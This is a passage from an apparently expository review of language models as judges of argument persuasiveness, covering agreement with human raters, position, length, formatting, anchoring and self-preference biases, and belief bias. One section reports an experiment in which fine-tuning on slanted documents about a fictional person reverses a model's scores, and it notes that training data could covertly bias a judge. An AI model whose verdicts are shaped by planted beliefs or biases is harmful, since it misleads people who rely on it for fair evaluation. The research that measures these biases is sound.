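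The 56.0% is about what such a majority would produce. If 65% of readers prefer argument A, two random readers both choose A in 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of cases and both choose B in 0.35 × 0.35 = 12%, so they agree in 54% of cases. The real figure is slightly higher because some pairs had larger majorities. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) likewise warns about its own results that a majority vote removes individual noise, so a model compared with the majority has an easier target than a person compared with another person.

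The same arithmetic shows how well GPT-5-mini would match one reader. When it sides with the majority, a random reader agrees with it 65.2% of the time, and when it sides with the minority, 34.8% of the time. Its expected agreement with one reader is therefore

0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 ≈ 0.57.

This is about the same as the 56% agreement between two people. The estimate may be slightly low, since the model did better on pairs where people agreed more. Because readers disagree with each other, even a perfect judge that always chose the majority's favourite would match a random reader only 65.2% of the time.

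| Study and model | What the model had to match | Model | One person | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescala and colleagues, GPT-4 | Majority view of which side argued better | 60.5% | 60.7% | 33% |
| Rescala and colleagues, GPT-4 | One voter's opinion after the debate | 44.4% | 39.9% | 33% |
| Ocampo and colleagues, Llama 70B | One crowd worker's choice of the better argument | 52.9% | Not measured | 36% |
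| Bamberger and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Majority's choice of the more persuasive argument | 72.0% | 65.2% | 50% |
| Bamberger and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | One reader's choice (calculated above) | 57% | 56% | 50% |

GPT-5-mini picked the majority's favourite in 36 of 50 pairs (72%), while a typical reader picks it 65% of the time. With so few pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 58% to 83%, so it is uncertain whether the model is better than a typical reader.

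Bamberger and colleagues also removed one participant at a time and asked whether the model agreed with the remaining readers at least as well as that participant had. It did in 84.1% of cases, but this includes every case in which the model and the participant made the same choice. A judge falls short only when it sides with the minority and the participant sides with the majority. Participants sided with the majority 65.2% of the time, so a coin toss would fall short in about 0.5 × 0.652 = 33% of cases and score about 67%. By the same reasoning, another randomly chosen reader would score about 77%. The model's 84% is about 17 points above chance and 7 points above another reader.

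The ceiling also depends on how different the texts are. All the arguments in this test came from one model, supported one policy and differed mainly in their structure and subtopics. Two attention checks in the survey each paired a top-ranked argument with a deliberately spoiled one, and 94% of the people recruited chose the better argument both times. People can agree on such pairs even when they agree on little else, so including some very bad texts can make a judge look better. The debate speeches ranged from human experts' speeches to GPT-2's output, which probably made them easier to rank than 50 pairs of similar arguments about plastic.

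Even experts can disagree when the texts are close in quality. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that two law graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs of legal arguments. But human disagreement doesn't explain every poor result. In de Wynter and Yuan's debates, the annotators agreed closely with each other about the parts of an argument, yet the models agreed little with them. The annotators had helped refine the scoring instructions in a trial round, which may have given them a shared understanding that the models lacked. In Ocampo and colleagues' collection, only one crowd worker labelled each pair, so nobody knows how close 52.9% is to the highest achievable figure.

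### From preferring an argument to changing one's mind

A judge that is good at picking the majority's favourite can be almost useless for predicting what will change someone's mind. Take GPT-5-mini's results as a starting point. It matches the majority's preference 72% of the time and one reader's preference about 57% of the time. Now suppose that, of two arguments, the one a reader calls more persuasive is also the one that would change that reader's mind in 70% of cases. This last figure is invented, but some gap of this kind is likely, since the Dutch readers who praised the causal argument for the cultural centre were not much persuaded by it. The model would then pick the argument that changes the reader's mind with probability

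0.57 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.30 ≈ 0.53.

With two equally likely answers, that is a kappa of about 0.06. So the same judge can match the majority more often than a typical rater does, but predict whether someone will change their mind only slightly better than chance.

Chen and colleagues collected forum replies, half of which had changed the reader's mind. The models' kappas of 0.079 to 0.178 on these replies mean that they were correct about 54% to 59% of the time. That is close to the 57% estimate for how often GPT-5-mini matches one reader's preference, though the similarity may be partly a coincidence because the two studies used different models and texts. Still, most of the apparent gap between "72% agreement" and "slight agreement" disappears when the model is compared with one person in both cases.

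Whether people change their minds also depends on things outside the text. De Wynter and Yuan turned the transcripts into audio with similar-sounding voices, so that the quality of the writing would not sway the audience. Three groups of five people listened. They reported changing their position 62% of the time in the group that did not know an AI was involved, and about 34% of the time in the two groups that knew. The groups are small, but the difference is a problem for any judge that reads only a transcript, because it would give the same verdict for all three audiences.

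A debate can also affect a model and a person differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people and models judged the same debates on questions with correct answers. Among the better-informed judges, the models' accuracy rose from 84% to 99% after the debate, while the people's rose only from 65% to 67%. When one person and two models then discussed the question, the models lost their gains and the people improved further, to 70%. These figures measure accuracy, not persuasiveness, but they are a reason not to use a model's change of opinion to predict a person's.

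### Tests of models from 2026

Newer models agree closely with human judges when the standard is clear. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol graded factual answers and agreed with human graders 90% to 93% of the time, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether chatbot replies broke a specific written rule. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (88.9%).

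The models' advantage shrinks when they judge how good a piece of reasoning is. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro assess legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When labelling whether something occurred in the text, the models matched people 96% to 98% of the time. Their quality scores, however, had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three human annotators, with GPT-5.5 the highest. Part of this gap reflects disagreement among the annotators, who barely agreed on some scores, such as comprehensiveness. The models still ranked the study's three experimental settings in the same order as people did, which again shows that averages over many texts are more trustworthy than a verdict on one.

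Newer models may also be better at recognising a close call than the judges that almost never declared a draw. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models and three human annotators which legal philosophy a court opinion reflected, and allowed the answer "hard to say". The models chose that answer more often on questions that divided the annotators. For most models, the most common disagreement with people was answering "hard to say" where people had taken a side. When GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed with people, however, they most often took the opposite side.

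## Do order, length and earlier scores change the verdict?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model judge gives statistics too much credit. The researcher collects many short arguments and makes a second version of each by adding a sentence with a statistic. An argument for a camera on Mill Road gains the sentence "In 40 towns, roads with new cameras had 30% fewer injuries the following year." The judge prefers the version with the statistic in 70% of pairs. Those versions are also 14 words longer, so the judge may be responding to the statistic, the extra length or both.

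To check, the researcher writes a third version with 14 extra words that contain no evidence: "Many people who live near this road have been discussing the matter for years." Suppose this padded version beats the original in 62% of pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, if the original has strength 1, the padded version has strength 0.62/0.38 = 1.63 and the statistical version 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. The statistical version should then beat the padded one in 2.33/(2.33 + 1.63) = 59% of pairs. At equal length, the statistic's advantage over an even split falls from 20 points to 9, so the first test overstated its effect by a factor of more than two.

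These numbers are invented, but length does affect judges' verdicts, as do order, layout, authorship and earlier scores. Any of these effects can be mistaken for a preference for one kind of evidence.

### Changing one feature at a time

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this kind of test with a method called CALM. A judge first chooses the better of two answers. Another model then changes one feature of an answer, or of the judge's instructions, while trying to keep the content the same, and the judge chooses again. The *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Some verdicts would change anyway, so the judge also repeats the original comparison.

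CALM covers twelve biases. The table shows results for five of them from six models released by mid-2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other seven biases concern faulty logic, fake citations, the names of the models that wrote the answers, the author's social identity, answers the judge wrote itself, knowing that an answer is a revision, and instructions to reason step by step.

| Change | Same verdict after the change | Same verdict with nothing changed |
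|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 57–83% | 86–93% |
| Lengthen the worse answer | 88–98% | 97–100% |
| Tell the judge that most people prefer one answer | 61–79% | 86–93% |
| Add an irrelevant remark about an answer's author | 71–88% | 86–93% |
| Add emotion to an answer | 65–80% | 97–100% |

The effect of emotion depended heavily on which answer became emotional. Most judges almost always kept their verdict when the worse answer became sad, angry or fearful, but when the better answer did, GPT-4o still chose it only 24% to 36% of the time. The questions were about mathematics and science, where an angry answer is out of place, so judges might react differently to an emotional speech.

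A judge should change its verdict when the logic of the better answer is made faulty. Ye and colleagues had a model scramble the reasoning of the better answer, and the judges stopped preferring it in 92% to 98% of cases. This suggests that judges notice chaotic reasoning, but fallacies in ordinary arguments are harder to spot. For example, the Mill Road speech reads well even though it leaves out the claim that the driver was speeding.

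CALM is cheap because it needs no human raters, but it relies on a model to change only the intended feature of an answer. Rewriting a proof in a sad tone, for example, may also make it less clear. The robustness rate also doesn't show which way verdicts shift. Because the length test lengthens only the worse answer, it can detect a judge that rewards padding but not one that punishes it.

### Order

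In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of very similar answers. They then had language models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 also favoured the name "Assistant A", and when the researchers changed the labels, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 56% of pairs.

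Some recent judges have almost no overall preference for either position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot questions. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model.

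Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when the gap is small, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that chooses whichever text comes first in 20% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 20% has a gap of zero. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. For the median judge, it did so 9% of the time on MT-Bench and 17% of the time on a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers.

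The reversal rate can be much higher when the texts are alike. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of the same news article, all of nearly equal length. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of their verdicts. They mostly favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, which was the first summary when the article was at the top and the second when it was at the bottom.

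The same judge can therefore favour the first text in one study and the second in another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the second text in both orders 273 times and the first in both orders 27 times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. The size of the bias also varies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* it chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first only once.

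Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports negligible position bias in five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, but the test used identical answers and allowed ties. Judge models from 2023 could pass that test too. Zheng and colleagues found that they always called identical answers a tie, even though order strongly affected their verdicts on similar answers. Matched pairs in a test of evidence are similar but not identical, so order is especially likely to affect the verdicts on them.

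Scoring texts one at a time removes the effect of their order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that rearranging the scoring instructions still changed scores. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in that study, switching from a fixed arrangement to a balanced mix of arrangements changed which answer scored best for 21% to 38% of prompts.

### Length

In the first, deliberately crude test of length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list before the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

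Recent results on length seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found practically no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges (at most 0.01), and concluded that length bias is now small under a standard pairwise prompt. Soumik had judges compare answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, where the right verdict was a tie. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. The Llama and Gemini models were also among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested.

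Soumik's result is more useful for tests of evidence because the compared answers had the same basic content. The near-zero correlations are hard to interpret because even an unbiased judge should prefer the longer answer somewhat more than half the time, since more informative answers are usually longer.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, uses a measure of length bias that partly allows for this. The measure is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 0.20. Judges in the study also often chose an informative answer over a correct one. When half the test pairs required a choice between the two, accuracy fell to just above chance.

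Extra words and extra information are hard to separate. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of the time, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After they made the models rewrite each summary until it was about 10% of the article's length, the average difference shrank to about one word and the longer summary won 57% of the time. Much of the preference disappeared with the length difference, but shortening a summary also removes facts. The judges may have been rewarding those facts, which would be reasonable.

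### Layout and the judge's own writing

Layout had the largest effect of the biases that Soumik compared, though Zheng and colleagues did not test it. Each answer had two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

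Formatting can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it could be justified. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, though two people are too few to establish what readers in general prefer. In a test of how models weigh evidence, a statistic in a bullet point could beat an anecdote in a paragraph because of its formatting.

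The evidence that judges favour their own writing is weaker. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and that Claude-v1 gave its own answers one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and some judges also favoured other models. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real.

Ye and colleagues compared the score a model gave its own answers with the scores other models gave the same answers. Qwen2 gave itself 7.64 out of 10 while the others gave it 6.58, but GPT-4o's figures were almost equal (7.01 and 6.89). ChatGPT rated itself lower than the others did, at 5.21 against 5.72. The measure ignores the direction of the difference, so ChatGPT's lower self-rating counts as bias too. It also can't distinguish a judge that favours its own answers from one that gives all answers high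 scores.

More recent studies don't find a general pattern of models favouring their own writing. In a study by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120b both wrote and judged summaries, and it did not favour its own summaries more than the other judges did. Soumik found that judges comparing Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently prefer those from their own model family. A model that writes the statistical versions for an experiment should still not be their only judge, because the bias appears in some models and using a different judge is easy.

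### Earlier scores left in view

When a student revises an essay, the grading program's prompt may still include the first draft's score. That score can act as an *anchor*, a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. In an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

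Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested for this effect in eight models with 192,000 attempted evaluations. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a text needed 4 to pass. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the standard. In another, it also included an attempt number, a statement that the text was a revision, and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, without telling the judges, so it contained no information about the text.

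Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when they saw the earlier score. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The share of evaluations that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 without the added details and about 4.36 with them, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. Because the attempt number appeared along with the score, the experiment can't show how much of the drop the score itself caused. It also can't show whether a high earlier score would raise later ones.

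A judge can reasonably use an earlier score if a competent grader gave it to the same text, because the score is then evidence of that text's quality. It is much weaker evidence about a revision. But using an earlier score harms an experiment that needs independent verdicts, whether or not the text has been revised.

Telling the judge to ignore the earlier score does not reliably work. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to ignore the details, and by 0.63 with instructions to reason step by step. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. Leaving old scores out of the prompt avoids the problem.

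### Asking the same judge again

Setting a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero should make its answers nearly repeatable. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, tested this on 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Three models each scored every answer three times at temperature zero, giving marks out of 10. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly consistent. The standard deviation of repeated scores for the same answer averaged 0.25 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro, which reached 1.16 on one answer.

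The three models also agreed with one another more than three human examiners did. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two raters, was 0.77 for the models and 0.36 for the examiners. Nearly all the difference came from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these 1 or 2 points, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. The official grading rules allow both the low and the high scores. On the other 12 answers, the models' alpha was 0.79 and the examiners' was 0.73.

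The researchers then added 23 more models, and 22 of the 26 gave the disputed answers scores close to those of the two lenient examiners. None consistently scored them as low as the strict examiner. Fifteen answers are a small sample, but they show that models can agree closely because they all take the same side of a legitimate dispute.

A judge can be consistent and still be biased. One that always picked the first text, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the largest position bias.

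### What the usual controls leave in place

Showing each pair in both orders stops a preference for one position from favouring either kind of evidence, but it can hide a real preference between them. Suppose a judge chooses the second of two equally good arguments 95% of the time, and would choose the statistic over the padding 59% of the time if position had no effect. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the statistic a win rate of about 97% in second place and 7% in first place. These average 52%, so the preference almost disappears. Counting only texts that win in both orders would still show the preference, but about 90% of the pairs would become ties.

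Letting the judge declare a tie somewhat reduces the effect of order. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% when they allowed the answer "equal" and made the judge assess each criterion before deciding. Some of this reduction comes from how they counted, since a judge that answers "equal" both times counts as consistent even though it chose neither argument.

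Texts with the same number of words, such as Hoeken's cultural-centre arguments, can still differ in layout, tone and amount of information. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers in Soumik's test, so comparing a statistic with empty padding could exaggerate how much that judge favours statistics. Replacing the padding with a relevant anecdote of the same length avoids this problem, but the result then shows only which of the two the judge favours, not whether either improved the argument.

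**Repeated runs.** Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not systematic bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which found a roughly 40-fold difference in stability between judges, notes this limit in its own main comparisons. These always put the reference answer first, so any preference the judge has for that position would remain after averaging.

Combining controls can improve some models' agreement with people. Soumik swapped the order of the answers and made the judge score five criteria and reason step by step. Agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. The best combination of judge and controls matched the human verdict 71% of the time.

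## Do models rate the argument or its conclusion?

When two arguments defend opposite sides of a question, a model judge may score one higher simply because it agrees with the conclusion. Researchers can match the arguments' length and layout and show them in both orders, but they can't make the conclusions the same.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether models rate the conclusion instead of the argument by using sentences that offer no reasons. One model rated the persuasiveness of "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" as 1 out of 7, with the explanation that the claim was dangerous and unfounded. It gave "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, citing "its reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence contains no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

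### Bare claims and full arguments

The researchers built a collection of 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims. Of these claims, 442 are misinformation, 348 are harmful (stereotypes, for example) and 473 are matters of opinion. The arguments take both sides and range from bare assertions to well-developed cases. Fifteen models scored the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

All 15 models scored the denial of a false or harmful claim higher than the claim itself. For bare assertions about harmful claims, the average gap on the 1-to-7 scale was 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.57 for GPT-4o mini, 2.51 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B. The largest gap in the study was 3.4 points. A bare assertion that a model agreed with could score 6 or 7, while a well-written argument for the other side scored 1 or 2.

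The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None of them removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. When the prompt told the model to set its own views aside, the gap grew in 35% to 43% of conditions. This shows that the instruction is unreliable, but it is weak evidence that the instruction backfires, because random variation would widen the gap in about half of the conditions if the instruction had no effect.

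Some prompts also asked for an explanation, and the researchers read the explanations for bare assertions that had scored 5 or more. In 1% of these cases the model cited specific studies or institutions that weren't in the assertion, and in 11% it referred vaguely to experts or a scientific consensus. In the other 88% it acknowledged that the argument lacked evidence but still scored it highly. For example, one model gave a 6 to the sentence "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act." It noted the lack of supporting evidence but called the sentence "a simple, clear, and generally accepted truth".

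A model's explanation may not show how it reached its score. Still, the 88% suggests that telling a judge to look for missing evidence won't be enough, since these judges had already found the fault but barely lowered their scores for it.

### How the gap grows in training

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and the makers of Tulu 3, an open model, published the version from each stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization, the next stage, it sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely. The last stage rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the gap between denials and claims at each stage, averaged over the four prompts.

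| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| After preference training | 2.40 | 3.24 |
| After training on checkable answers | 2.41 | 3.17 |

The gap was already there after the first stage of training. Preference training widened it by about 30%, and the last stage hardly changed it. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the bias to the content of the training data rather than to the training method, because it persists under all three methods. But each stage changes the data as well as the method, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Running preference training on a different set of answers would be a more direct test.

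A model that has learned to reject dangerous claims might also avoid calling them "persuasive" because the word sounds like approval. Some of the gap would then reflect caution about harm rather than confusion between truth and rhetoric. The wording could also contribute, since the denials usually contain "not", unlike most of the original claims.

### The fictional person

An obvious defence of the models is that they are tracking the truth. Bleach does not cure COVID-19, and perhaps a true statement deserves a higher score than a false one. To test this defence, the researchers needed a topic on which there was no truth to track, so they invented a person called Dr. Soriel Anvik. The experiment had four steps:

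1. OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, scored assertions and arguments about Anvik.
2. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 1,002 biographical documents that praised Anvik.
3. They trained another copy on 836 documents that criticised Anvik.
4. Both copies scored assertions and arguments about Anvik, and the researchers compared the scores with those from before the training.

After the favourable documents, the ratings of "Soriel Anvik is honest" and "Soriel Anvik is smart" both rose from 1 to 6, while the ratings of two strong arguments against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. After the unfavourable documents, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7, and the rating of "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1.

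Each sentence had the same words before and after training, and no facts about Anvik existed to make it true or false. Only the model's beliefs had changed, so they must have caused the change in scores. The word "not" can't explain this change, because the scores of positive sentences rose or fell depending on the documents.

These examples are among the largest changes. On average, the favourable documents raised scores for positive assertions by about 1.2 points and lowered those for the stronger negative arguments by 1.0 to 1.1. The unfavourable documents raised scores for negative assertions by 1.3 points and lowered those for positive ones by 1.7. The training was also intensive, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the unfavourable ones, although the unfavourable documents already had an effect after 100 passes. The model's scoring was also odd before the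 training, when it gave a 7 to the bare claim that Anvik was compassionate without having read anything about Anvik. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs can change scores, but not how much of the gap on real claims in larger models comes from belief.

A developer who trains a model on a company's documents could unintentionally bias how the model judges arguments about that company. Ordinary tests of the model's abilities would not reveal the bias.

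### Should a prior belief count?

Prior beliefs should affect what a reader concludes, but not how much credit the reader gives an argument for that conclusion. Someone could accept the Anvik result and still defend the model by pointing out that a thousand documents calling a person honest are some reason to think the person is honest, and that a sensible reader does not forget what they already know when they meet a new argument. But this only justifies using the documents to judge whether the person is honest, not to rate the argument.

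Bayes' rule separates the two. It works with odds, so a 90% chance that a claim is true becomes odds of 9 to 1. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an argument for the camera on Mill Road reports a result that is three times as likely if cameras prevent injuries as if they don't. Its likelihood ratio is 3. A resident who starts at 9 to 1 in favour ends at 27 to 1, or 96%. A resident who starts at 1 to 9 ends at 3 to 9, or 25%. They heard the same argument and gave it the same weight, but they still disagree.

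A bare assertion from an unknown speaker has a ratio close to 1, so it leaves both residents where they were.

| | Resident who starts at 90% | Resident who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| After a bare assertion (ratio 1) | 90% | 10% |
| After the argument (ratio 3) | 96% | 25% |

A judge that scored arguments by its final belief would give 90% to an empty assertion it already agreed with and only 25% to real evidence for a claim it doubted. The 15 models showed the same pattern. A judge of strength should report the likelihood ratios, which are 1 for the assertion and 3 for the evidence, regardless of what the judge believed beforehand.

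The high scores aren't justified either if "persuasive" means how much an argument changes belief. The argument moves the doubtful resident by 15 percentage points and the confident one by only 6, because a belief already at 90% has little room to increase. A judge that predicted changes of belief should therefore predict little change from a bare statement of something its readers already accept. It should report the final belief only when the question is whether the claim is true, as in fact-checking.

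A judge still needs background knowledge to estimate the ratio. The argument that bleach will kill viruses in the body because it kills them on a kitchen table is obviously weak only to someone who knows what bleach does to a body. Prior beliefs can also give a judge reason to doubt the evidence itself. If a study reported that one camera had prevented 99% of injuries in a whole county, a reader could reasonably suspect an error in the data and lower the ratio. In both cases the judge can point to a faulty premise, inference or source. A false conclusion is not a fault of that kind, and when the argument is a bare assertion, the judge has only the conclusion to assess.

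In principle, a researcher could calculate the ratio by asking a model how likely a claim is before and after it reads the argument, but this fails when the model is already nearly certain. An argument with a ratio of 3 raises a probability of 99% to about 99.7%. If the model rounds that down to 99%, the argument appears worthless, and if it rounds up to 100%, the calculated ratio is infinite. This problem affects much misinformation, which is so clearly false that a model would be nearly certain about it.

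### Essays, debates and documents

Zahraei and colleagues checked whether the bias appears in other kinds of judgment, using 200 of the false or harmful claims and seven models.

In the essay test, the models graded well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions. Essays that defended a harmful claim lost 3.40 points with Gemma 2 9B and 2.76 with GPT-4o mini, but only 0.24 with Llama 3.1 8B. Part of such a penalty could be fair if the grade covers the truth of the premises, since an essay defending a stereotype probably has to use false ones. A grader who marks only the writing should not deduct points for them.

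In the debate test, two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, and the models gave the debater on the true side a higher score. On harmful claims the gap was 2.22 points for Gemma 2 9B, 2.05 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for OLMo 3 7B. The order of the speeches did not explain it. Asking OLMo for reasons raised its gap from 0.36 to 2.86, and the reasons it gave were about factual accuracy rather than the quality of the speeches. Across all the tasks, asking for reasons widened the gap in 40% of conditions, which is no more than chance would produce, but even one increase as large as OLMo's makes the request risky.

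In the fact-checking test, models received a document that supported a false claim. Gemma 2 9B overrode the document in 90% of misinformation cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 89%, GPT-4o mini in 39% and OLMo 3 7B in 19%. Overriding the document is a fault if the model's task is to say what the document supports, but not if its task is to protect readers from falsehoods.

Llama 3.1 8B was among the most likely to override a document and the least likely to penalise an essay. A model's result on one test of belief bias is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on a different task.

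### Does better reasoning solve the problem?

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and none was among the best available in December 2026. A stronger reasoner might find it easier to separate an argument from its conclusion. Syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, can test this because logic settles whether the conclusion follows. For example, suppose that everything with an engine needs oil and that cars need oil. The conclusion that cars have engines is true, but it does not follow from these premises, since things without engines might need oil too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes several earlier experiments in which models, as people do, tended to accept invalid arguments like this one because the conclusion was plausible.

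Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and plausibility agree, minus its accuracy when they conflict. Belief bias averaged 10.8 percentage points. It was below 2 for the four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, and 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B.

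The largest figures are misleading because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as implausible. As a result, most of the syllogisms in which logic and plausibility agree are invalid (64 of 82), while most of those in which they conflict are valid (58 of 78). A program that always answered "incorrect" would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, for an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid syllogisms. Its tendency to answer "incorrect" accounts for about 43 of its 46.9 points.

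The best models' small gaps are more informative, because a model that gets about 99% of both groups right makes almost no errors of either kind. These models can ignore an implausible conclusion when the prompt defines a good argument as one whose conclusion follows from its premises.

Persuasiveness has no such definition, and a model that is good at logic may not be good at judging persuasiveness, so newer models need to be tested on persuasion itself. DeepSeek V3.1 judged 96% of the syllogisms correctly, but its successor, DeepSeek V3.2, still had one of the largest gaps between claims and denials in the persuasion study.

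### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

Many debates, unlike those about false claims, have no right answer, which makes a judge's agreement with one side harder to detect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied such questions, mostly moral dilemmas, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They first asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 questions, and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against their own views, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner.

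All four models did better when they defended their own view. They may argue better for what they believe, which would be good news for people who want to use debate to find out when an AI system is wrong. But if the judge tended to share the debaters' views, a model would win more often on its own side even if it argued equally well on both. When the debaters wrote their speeches at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with the debaters and sides rearranged. On average, 84.5% of those verdicts went to the same side, compared with about 58% if the judge had chosen at random.

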